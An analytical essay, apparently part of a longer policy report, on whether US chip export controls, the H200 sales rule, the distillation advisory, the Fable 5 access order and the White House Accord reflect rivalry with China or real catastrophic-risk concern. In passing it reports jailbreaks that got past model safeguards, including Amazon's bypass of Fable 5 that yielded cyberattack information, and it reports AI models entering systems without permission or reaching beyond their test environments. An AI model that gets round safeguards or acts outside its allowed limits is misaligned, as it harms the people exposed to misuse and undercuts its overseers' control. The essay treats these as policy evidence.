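On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The Commerce Department said that China used such technology to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Of these reasons, only weapons of mass destruction clearly concern catastrophic risk, and none involves losing control of an AI system.

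The department soon widened the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a rule that took effect in November 2023 kept the licence requirement for all of China and added a worldwide one based on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese company's branch in Singapore therefore needs a licence too. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the department confirmed this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026.

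These targets match the stated danger only loosely, because a Chinese hospital needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory. Washington could instead list dangerous organisations by name, as it did with Huawei. Organisations can evade a list by buying through subsidiaries, which is a practical reason to cover the whole country. But in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its export-control lists to the affiliates of listed organisations. A sponsor worried mainly about particular weapons makers would have been reluctant to suspend that rule while keeping the controls on everyone else.

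In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the proposal that governments should manage AI by managing access to computing power. Researchers who worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists, developed the idea. Around 2021 and 2022, the focus narrowed to China as a state that might misuse AI or reach human-level AI first. Triolo adds that former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre with major funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), drove much of the Biden administration's work on the controls. If Triolo is right, some of the people behind the controls had a real interest in AI safety, even though the official reasons were mostly military.

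The chip controls do badly on the third and fourth questions. A French laboratory with a poor safety record could buy the chips freely, while a Chinese one could not gain access by testing its models well. However, a year after the first controls, the Biden administration also ordered American developers to report safety tests of their largest models. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but kept most of the chip controls, so the controls are better evidence of an effort to contain China under Trump than under Biden.

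Biden's officials also showed they could write a conditional rule. Their AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chips worldwide. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it also controlled exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of certain advanced closed models. That would have affected American companies moving their own models abroad. The rule offered access to companies and countries willing to take safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. China could not take up the offer. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

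### What the chip sales show

The US government has not consistently denied China chips either. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials would now consider each licence application for such chips from an end user in China on its merits, instead of presuming that they would refuse it. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that it will ship no more than half as much of the same product to China as to users in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and an independent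 American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.

A large H200 order could make a big difference to a Chinese developer. An H200 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run on 20,000 of the chips would take about ten weeks to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in the American state laws. The rule lets officials approve 20,000 H200s for China for every 40,000 sold to users in the United States.

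Someone determined to contain Chinese AI would not sell these chips, and someone who thought Chinese laboratories dangerously careless would sell them only with conditions on how the laboratories trained and tested their models. The conditions in the rule's preamble concern chip supply, prohibited buyers, remote customers and hardware performance. A laboratory could satisfy all of them without ever checking whether its model could help make a biological weapon. Officials might still raise the matter when they review an application, but the elaborate hardware testing makes it harder to argue that they could not have asked for any testing of the models.

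Commercial advantage explains the sales better. Nvidia wanted the revenue, and *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data centre company Introl, says the chips carry a 25% tariff, so the government would gain too. Trade bargaining may also have played a part. The sales could also be a subtler strategy for staying ahead, since Jensen Huang argues that China will depend on American technology for longer if it can buy some of it.

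The rule gives some support to that last explanation. It cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and says its conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The aim was evidently to sell chips and still stay ahead. But the rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore get a more favourable review for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, although either could train the same model. It is hard to think of a danger that would justify treating the two differently.

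### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a foreign data centre. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China has laboratories close to the frontier. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

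The bureau names several dangers: better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Some of these are catastrophic risks and others are ordinary worries about a rival. The rule also has an exemption that fits these dangers. Chinese companies may still rent chips to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. Someone who only wanted to hurt China's technology industry would have little reason to allow this.

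The rule's threshold is harder to justify on the basis of frontier models alone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that access becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast a group of chips can compute. That is about 760 H200s, at about 15,800 units each. On the assumptions above, that many chips would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in about two months.

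A low threshold may still have a safety purpose. A company could split its work among several data centres to stay under a higher one, and running a finished model to find software flaws takes far less computing power than training it. But the low threshold also applies to a company building a medical assistant, which would need a licence that officials might refuse.

Triolo had criticised the military argument for such controls the year before. He argued that no government would let military contractors send sensitive data to a foreign cloud service, so cutting off the service would not stop the contractors. This is probably right about a weapons designer's own files, but less persuasive about a general model, which a civilian company could train abroad and the army could then use at home.

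The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ranked China's overtaking the United States as a bigger danger than unsafe AI. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal that had just cost Huang the leadership of Nvidia. Domestic politics therefore helps explain the timing, but the scandal was about China's access to Americans and their technology and had little to do with AI running out of control.

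The rule treats a company from an allied country more leniently than an equally dangerous Chinese one. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau fears middlemen will divert them. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore apply for a licence that its American competitor in the same city does not need. Washington may find it easier to hold American owners to account, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

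China objected on 17 November, after the department published the text. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching national security to interfere in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from an understanding between the two presidents. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law to control what people do in another. That complaint has substance, since the bureau is considering import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

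The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Nobody had enforced that control, so the repeal changed little in practice. Still, a sponsor who worried that dangerous models might spread would have had a reason to replace the control.

### The quarrel over distillation

Chinese developers can also use distillation to learn from American models without American chips. The legal and security site Lawfare says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported large distillation campaigns in February 2026. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

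On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judge that the Chinese government probably knew. They also write that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so this copying took three months at most.

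The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, in which case only the dates are wrong. Even so, the companies' own reports make it likely that large-scale distillation took place.

In their summary, the agencies describe the danger as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and the advisory fits that danger well because the named companies saved time and money by copying. Its connection to catastrophe is weaker. The copied skills include legal work, creative writing and customer service, but also software engineering, which is useful for cyberattacks. An earlier White House memo mentioned lost safeguards, but the ones quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)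 were meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" and would do little to prevent terrorism.

A better safety argument is that a company can copy a model's abilities without copying its refusals, and if it publishes the copy, anyone can remove whatever safeguards remain. A sponsor worried about this would also object to an American company doing the same.

On 9 September, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). This is only partly convincing, because the agencies themselves call distillation legitimate and useful, and object to companies that break terms of use and hide who they are. Distilling a model that its owner has released for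 anyone to use is different from opening thousands of false accounts.

The ministry's complaint about who issued the advisory is better. According to the longer Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the spokesperson said that Washington was tying the interests of a few companies to national security, and suspected the agencies of endorsing the regional restrictions in American companies' user agreements. A Chinese laboratory can escape the accusation in the sense that it can stop distilling, but the ownership ban prevents it from becoming an ordinary paying customer of Anthropic, however careful it is.

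The advisory is not binding. It recommends that American companies detect suspected distillers, share information about them and "subtly alter" the answers they get. Altering answers could do harm if a company wrongly suspected a customer such as a hospital, which would then get worse answers without knowing it.

### How a lead might buy safety

All these measures can be defended without assuming that Chinese developers are careless. A company with a competitor close behind will be tempted to shorten its safety tests, whereas a longer lead lets it take its time. Suppose an American company always wants to stay at least four months ahead. With a six-month lead, it can accept two months of delay for safety work, and with an 18-month lead, it can accept 14. Chips are what a Chinese competitor would find hardest to replace, so restricting them widens the lead.

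If this argument is sound, the danger comes from the race, and a careful Chinese laboratory three months behind adds to the pressure just as a careless one does. The controls would then not need to fit the danger in the ordinary way, and the lack of a safety exit would be less suspicious. But a lead only delays the day when a second developer can build something dangerous. It prevents a disaster only if somebody uses the delay to build defences or learn how to control the systems, and then gets those methods to the second developer or reaches an agreement with it.

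The fullest version of the argument is in Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. It describes two futures. In the good one, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad one, Chinese companies are only months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models too early and make governments afraid to regulate them. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

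The company also presents evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The US government's AI testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures make it more plausible that someone sincerely worried about risk would restrict Chinese companies, though the testing centre and the company, an American competitor, are both interested parties.

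Much of the paper is about Anthropic's other concerns, including automated repression and Chinese military power, and its wish for democracies to "set the rules and norms" for AI. In the future Anthropic hopes for, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. A safety argument does not require that outcome, but a wish to write the rules or to sell more AI would explain why Anthropic favors it.

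In the paper's good future, the American lead is also still growing in 2028. If companies were using the lead to make time for safety work, it would probably shrink, unless chip controls were widening it faster than the delays reduced it. The paper's three policy recommendations cover chip loopholes, distillation and exports of American AI, and none includes a slowdown by American companies. Four months later Dario Amodei did call for a slowdown that would use some of the lead, which suggests the company was already close to that idea. But the paper, published in May, explained much more about how to gain a lead than about what to do with it.

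### Why a lead might make things worse

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off even if neither wanted a fight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Beijing cannot tell whether Washington wants a two-year lead for careful testing or for military dominance, and the same lead would serve either purpose. Outsiders can count missiles much more easily than they can judge what an AI system can do. A government that feared a permanent disadvantage might cut its own safety work to catch up.

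They also see a danger of war. If one side believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might sabotage or attack the other's data centres. Taiwan would be an obvious place for a crisis because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They think such an attack is unlikely for now, partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and partly because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to build it. That makes the objection more serious, since American pressure could start the very race that an American lead is supposed to make safe.

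Another worry is that the controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic doubts this. It notes that Beijing's main industrial programmes began years before the controls, and cites an estimate that the computing power of Huawei's chips will fall from 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 to 2% in 2027. The estimate is good evidence that China will not catch up next year, but weaker evidence about 2035. Huawei's output could also be growing while its percentage falls, if Nvidia's is growing faster. Beijing wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls gave Chinese laboratories a reason to buy them even when they were worse. If China did become self-sufficient, Washington would lose the controls as a bargaining tool.

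It is also difficult to ask a country for help while restricting it. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem from Beijing's side, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants to cooperate on safety while denying China computing power. Triolo's essay in The Cairo Review makes the stronger claim that the controls have blocked any global safety regime, because none can work without China.

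Anthropic would reply that a country that is behind has more reason to bargain. That may be true, but a country far ahead has less reason to offer anything. The record so far does not fully support Triolo's claim. When China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the distillation advisory, it said in the same statement that it was willing to hold constructive talks on AI risks.

### How to tell whether anyone spends the lead

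Supporters of the defence make a prediction that others can check: as the lead grows, American developers will take more time over safety. The following would help to confirm it:

- Before the lead arrives, companies or officials state how many months of it they would give up, and for what work.
- Companies test their best models for longer when the Chinese are further behind. A pause after an accident counts for less.
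- Washington requires safety testing at home while it restricts chips abroad.
- American developers share methods for controlling AI with Chinese ones, even when they keep the models themselves secret.
- Officials offer to relax a restriction if Chinese laboratories meet a standard that outsiders can verify.

If the gap widened from six months to 18 and companies still released models as fast as they could, the safety defence would have failed by its own standard, even though the companies had been free to slow down.

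At present the Commerce Department restricts the chips, but private companies decide how long to test their models. The chip rules don't require a company to use the extra time on safety, and each company also has American competitors to worry about. OpenAI may be two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only two weeks ahead of Anthropic. The lead over China can improve safety only if something also restrains the race among American companies. If someone who defends the chip restrictions as a way to gain time for safety also supports a common rule at home, that is a good sign that they are sincere.

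### How strongly each measure supports the containment reading

In the earlier illustration, knowing just that a measure was rival-only favoured containment over risk concern by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The details of each measure justify adjusting that ratio. The numbers below are again invented and assume an observer who starts at 50%.

| Measure | Chance if containment is the motive | Chance if risk concern is the motive | Likelihood ratio | New confidence in containment |
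|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls under Biden | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 67% |
| H200 sales, January 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% |

The remote-access rule is the strongest evidence of containment. It sorts customers by nationality, starts far below the frontier and offers no safety exit, and the administration behind it had dropped the reporting rule for American developers. The exemption for recommender systems lowers the ratio. The Biden controls have many of the same faults, but the Biden administration also made some demands of American developers. The advisory is better evidence of commercial advantage than of containment, because American AI companies would want it wherever their imitators lived.

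The H200 sales would be unlikely under either containment or risk concern, so they do not help an observer choose between the two motives. They are evidence against a single American plan to deny China chips. Multiplying the four ratios would overstate the evidence, because some of the same sponsors and beliefs are behind the measures.

These results plainly support the containment reading's claim that Washington has tried to slow Chinese AI, at least some of the time. Its claim that talk of catastrophe served as cover is less clear, because the official texts rely mainly on military danger and American leadership, and the H200 rule openly refers to superiority. That claim is more plausible for Anthropic's *2028*, which does make a safety case for holding China back. But Anthropic is just as open about wanting democracies to write the rules, so the paper is stronger evidence of rule-setting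 ambition than of a hidden motive.

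## Watch what the government does when safety and national lead conflict

Support for chip controls is hard to interpret because the controls might both prevent a disaster and keep America ahead, so an official who cared about only one of these aims could still support them. An official's priorities are easier to see when the aims conflict, because getting more of one then means giving up some of the other.

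Suppose a measure serves both aims, and that an official who puts safety first and one who puts the national lead first would each support it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an observer learns nothing from the support. Now suppose a different measure would make AI safer but cost some of the lead. The safety-first official might support it 70% of the time and the lead-first official 10% of the time. A refusal then has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, and an observer who began at 50% should become 75% confident that the lead comes first. If the official supports the measure, that confidence should fall to about 13%. (These numbers are invented.)

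A government can put its lead ahead of safety without trying to contain China, for example by letting its own companies develop AI faster, which does nothing to slow Chinese companies. It may want the lead for military power, for money or to write the world's rules. So the test can show that a government put another motive ahead of safety without showing which one.

This test can also mislead when the official doesn't believe in the danger. Someone who ignores a fire alarm to fetch a laptop may value the laptop more than their life, but more likely they think the alarm is false. An official who does believe in the danger may think a particular measure won't reduce it. It therefore helps to know what the official says about the danger, and whether they support safety measures that would barely reduce the lead.

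### Overriding state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, three weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", ABC News reported, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to. He also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with AI laws. He argued that letting states clutter the industry with rules was too risky in the race with China.

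The White House said it would leave alone state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but it didn't include laws to prevent an AI catastrophe. The laws it spared also burden AI companies, so the administration was willing to accept some burden for dangers that it, or its voters, took seriously.

The China argument is weak against any one of these laws. Publishing a safety framework, or risking a $1 million fine, probably wouldn't shrink the lead of a company like OpenAI by much. The argument is stronger against 50 different laws, which could take up a lot of engineers' and lawyers' time. But someone worried mainly about a patchwork would want one federal safety law to replace it, and the order didn't create one.

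On 4 June 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House did propose a replacement, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate their use. Large developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

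The draft's two lead sponsors invoked American leadership in AI without naming China. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted the United States to continue "to lead the world in AI". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, openly expressed rule-setting ambition when she said the draft positioned the country "to set the global standard on AI".

Still, the draft would sacrifice much less safety than the executive order. Under the draft, a 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, whereas the state laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The main loss would be the states' freedom to set stricter rules. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. That ceiling would last three years, which is a long time in AI. Three years before the draft appeared,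 OpenAI's GPT-4 had been out for only three months.

By mid-June, neither attempt had removed a state law, and ABC News found no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money under the order. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. In a national policy framework, the White House (2026) had also urged Congress to override state laws, but this was still only a proposal in July. The House draft drew harsh criticism from both parties, and in September Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

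### Three answers to the calls for a slowdown

The clearest conflict came in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for AI development to slow down. Slowing down would give companies more time for safety work, but the United States would lose some of its lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump answered on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated, and that he did not want to give up the country's edge over China. This is strong evidence that concern about risk does not drive his AI policy, but weaker evidence of what he would sacrifice if he were frightened. He also said that guardrails could be added (Ingham, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*).

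House Speaker Mike Johnson gave two answers that don't fit together well. On 13 September he said that people should "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he argued that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). But he also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should."

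If every leading American company slowed down voluntarily for six months, China would gain as much ground as it would from a six-month moratorium. Someone who cared most about the lead should object to both. Johnson may have expected a voluntary slowdown to be shorter or easier to reverse. But a dislike of regulation, which is common in American politics and has little to do with China, explains his answer at least as well.

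Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer is more revealing. Qi cites a Reuters report that Bessent wanted AI labs held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Unlike Trump, he did not dismiss the concern, but he still gave priority to the lead, as he had before.

An official who sincerely feared catastrophe could also have refused to slow down, for fear that careless foreign developers would catch up. Such an official should be eager for precautions that let American companies keep up their pace, such as mandatory testing or outside audits. Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Three months earlier, Trump's administration had tried a tougher measure on one company.

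### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. PPC Land, a trade news site, described the order as a return to earlier policy, since Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety 17 months before.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found prompts that got around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent and other senior officials that Fable 5 had produced information useful for cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

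At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of American export-control powers for this kind of purpose.

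The government cited national security. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. But it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

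Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless coding requests. Government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

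Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

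The order interrupted the business of one of America's leading AI companies, which a government trying to preserve a national lead would not ordinarily do. Officials may not have intended all of the damage, because the order as written left Americans free to use the models. But they could see within hours that Anthropic had shut out its American customers too, and they kept the order in force for 18 days.

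The order restricted access by nationality, which fits the stated danger badly. An American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one. The order also barred British citizens, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. When Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report, several did just as well, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if they are right, any dangerous capability the order denied to foreigners was available to them elsewhere.

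The line has a more innocent explanation. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes that term from the letter that ended the controls. The Commerce Department could already use export law, which sorts people by nationality. An official who wanted the model offline quickly might have used it for lack of anything better.

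Containment of China explains the order poorly. The order treated a Canadian the same as a Chinese citizen, and Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China or companies under majority Chinese ownership. The government also let foreigners back in after accepting a technical repair and promises about security, whereas Chinese buyers of chips have never had the option of addressing safety concerns to get restrictions lifted.

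It is harder to rule out that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk less than four months earlier, and the government gained much better access to its work from the June dispute. However, Sobhan reports that OpenAI, which had no similar dispute with the Pentagon, also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month at the government's request. Altman was not pleased with the process either. OpenAI's case is a clearer example of the government putting safety ahead of speed, though the government only made a request there, rather than giving an order as it did to Anthropic.

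On balance, both episodes suggest that officials were worried enough about cyberattacks to hold up American products. But Sobhan reports that the administration feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries, and Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). This national focus is narrower than concern about catastrophic risk, which does not depend on who would cause the catastrophe.

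### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after dismissing the calls to slow down, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection: companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all.

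The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
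| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The companies should have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

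Containment can't explain duties that fall only on American companies, but the administration's other conduct that day doesn't suggest that it had come to take catastrophic risk much more seriously. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. A real change of motive should have affected something harder for the administration to give up, such as the campaign against state laws.

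Recent accidents explain the accord's timing and some of its wording. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this to incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also treats the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

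The accidents don't explain why the response was voluntary, but a wish to head off legislation might, especially as Zuckerberg, whose company would have to obey any new law, reportedly drafted the text. David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as if the job were done, while Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves room for "laws or regulations" later, which a group determined to prevent them might have left out. But the phrase is too vague to commit anyone to anything.

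The most likely explanation combines the two. The accidents made it awkward for the administration to do nothing, and a pledge was the easiest response. We will have better evidence if officials cite the accord as a reason to reject a safety bill, or if a company misses a deadline and the White House does nothing.

The accord has hardly tested the administration's priorities, because none of its steps requires a company to slow down. An official who puts the national lead first can support auditors as readily as one who puts safety first. The two goals will conflict if an auditor finds a fault in a model that is ready for release, the repair would take three months, and a Chinese competitor is close behind.

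### Whose choices these were

Judging by its record, the Trump administration usually puts the national lead, or freedom from regulation, ahead of precautions against catastrophe when the danger is general and disputed. But it has been willing to hold back American companies when the danger was specific, concerned computer security and might help a foreign enemy.

Trump's order against state laws and his answer in September probably come from the same belief about the race with China, so together they provide little more evidence than one choice would. They also don't represent everyone's view in Washington. The six House members who wrote the June draft wanted daily fines for unsafe developers, while their Speaker wanted the companies to regulate themselves.

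Trump's executive order threatened states' federal funding, but Illinois legislators still passed their safety law almost unanimously. Asked about the threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "we're pretty independent." The White House's conduct is, if anything, evidence that legislators like Edly-Allen were willing to take a risk for the law.

Companies also have to be judged by how they handle their own conflicts, which are usually between safety and their lead over one another. Amodei and Zuckerberg signed the same accord, but their signatures don't show what either would do if an auditor asked for a delay. The President's refusal to slow down shows even less about that, because he doesn't decide how long Anthropic tests its models.

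## Check what the rival is offered in return

American leaders rejected a slowdown in September 2026 largely because they expected China to use it to catch up. That objection would be much weaker if China slowed down too, so it helps to know whether a sponsor would accept a mutual slowdown.

This is the reciprocity test. A sponsor worried about catastrophe should accept limits on its own side in return for limits on the rival that it can verify, because the disaster could start in either country. A sponsor seeking an advantage should refuse a fair exchange or set terms that lock in its lead. Few AI proposals have reached a negotiating table, so an observer usually has to work from a text and ask four things about it:

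1. Do both sides face the same ceiling, or do the terms preserve the gap between them?
2. Can each side inspect the other?
3. Does the rival have a say in drafting and changing the rules?
4. Do the restrictions end when someone meets a stated condition?

It is hard to judge whether a deal treats both countries equally, because a negotiator could call very different terms equal. Suppose the largest American training runs use 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese runs use 20. If both countries freeze at those levels or cut by half, the United States keeps its fivefold lead. A common ceiling of 100 lets China catch up, while a common ceiling of 10 makes the United States give up 90 units and China only 10.

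In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a common ceiling of zero for a whole class of missiles. The Soviets had more of them, so they destroyed 1,846 and the Americans 846. Under a low common ceiling on AI, the leading country would also have to give up more than its rivals. A freeze would preserve its lead, so it is easier to win support for one in Washington. A sponsor may propose a freeze to keep that lead or just to get an agreement that can pass.

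### Four American proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. A week after the letter, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out a plan that begins with American companies. The most ambitious of these texts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), is older and describes a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

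| Proposal | Limits | Inspection | Who writes the rules | When limits end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
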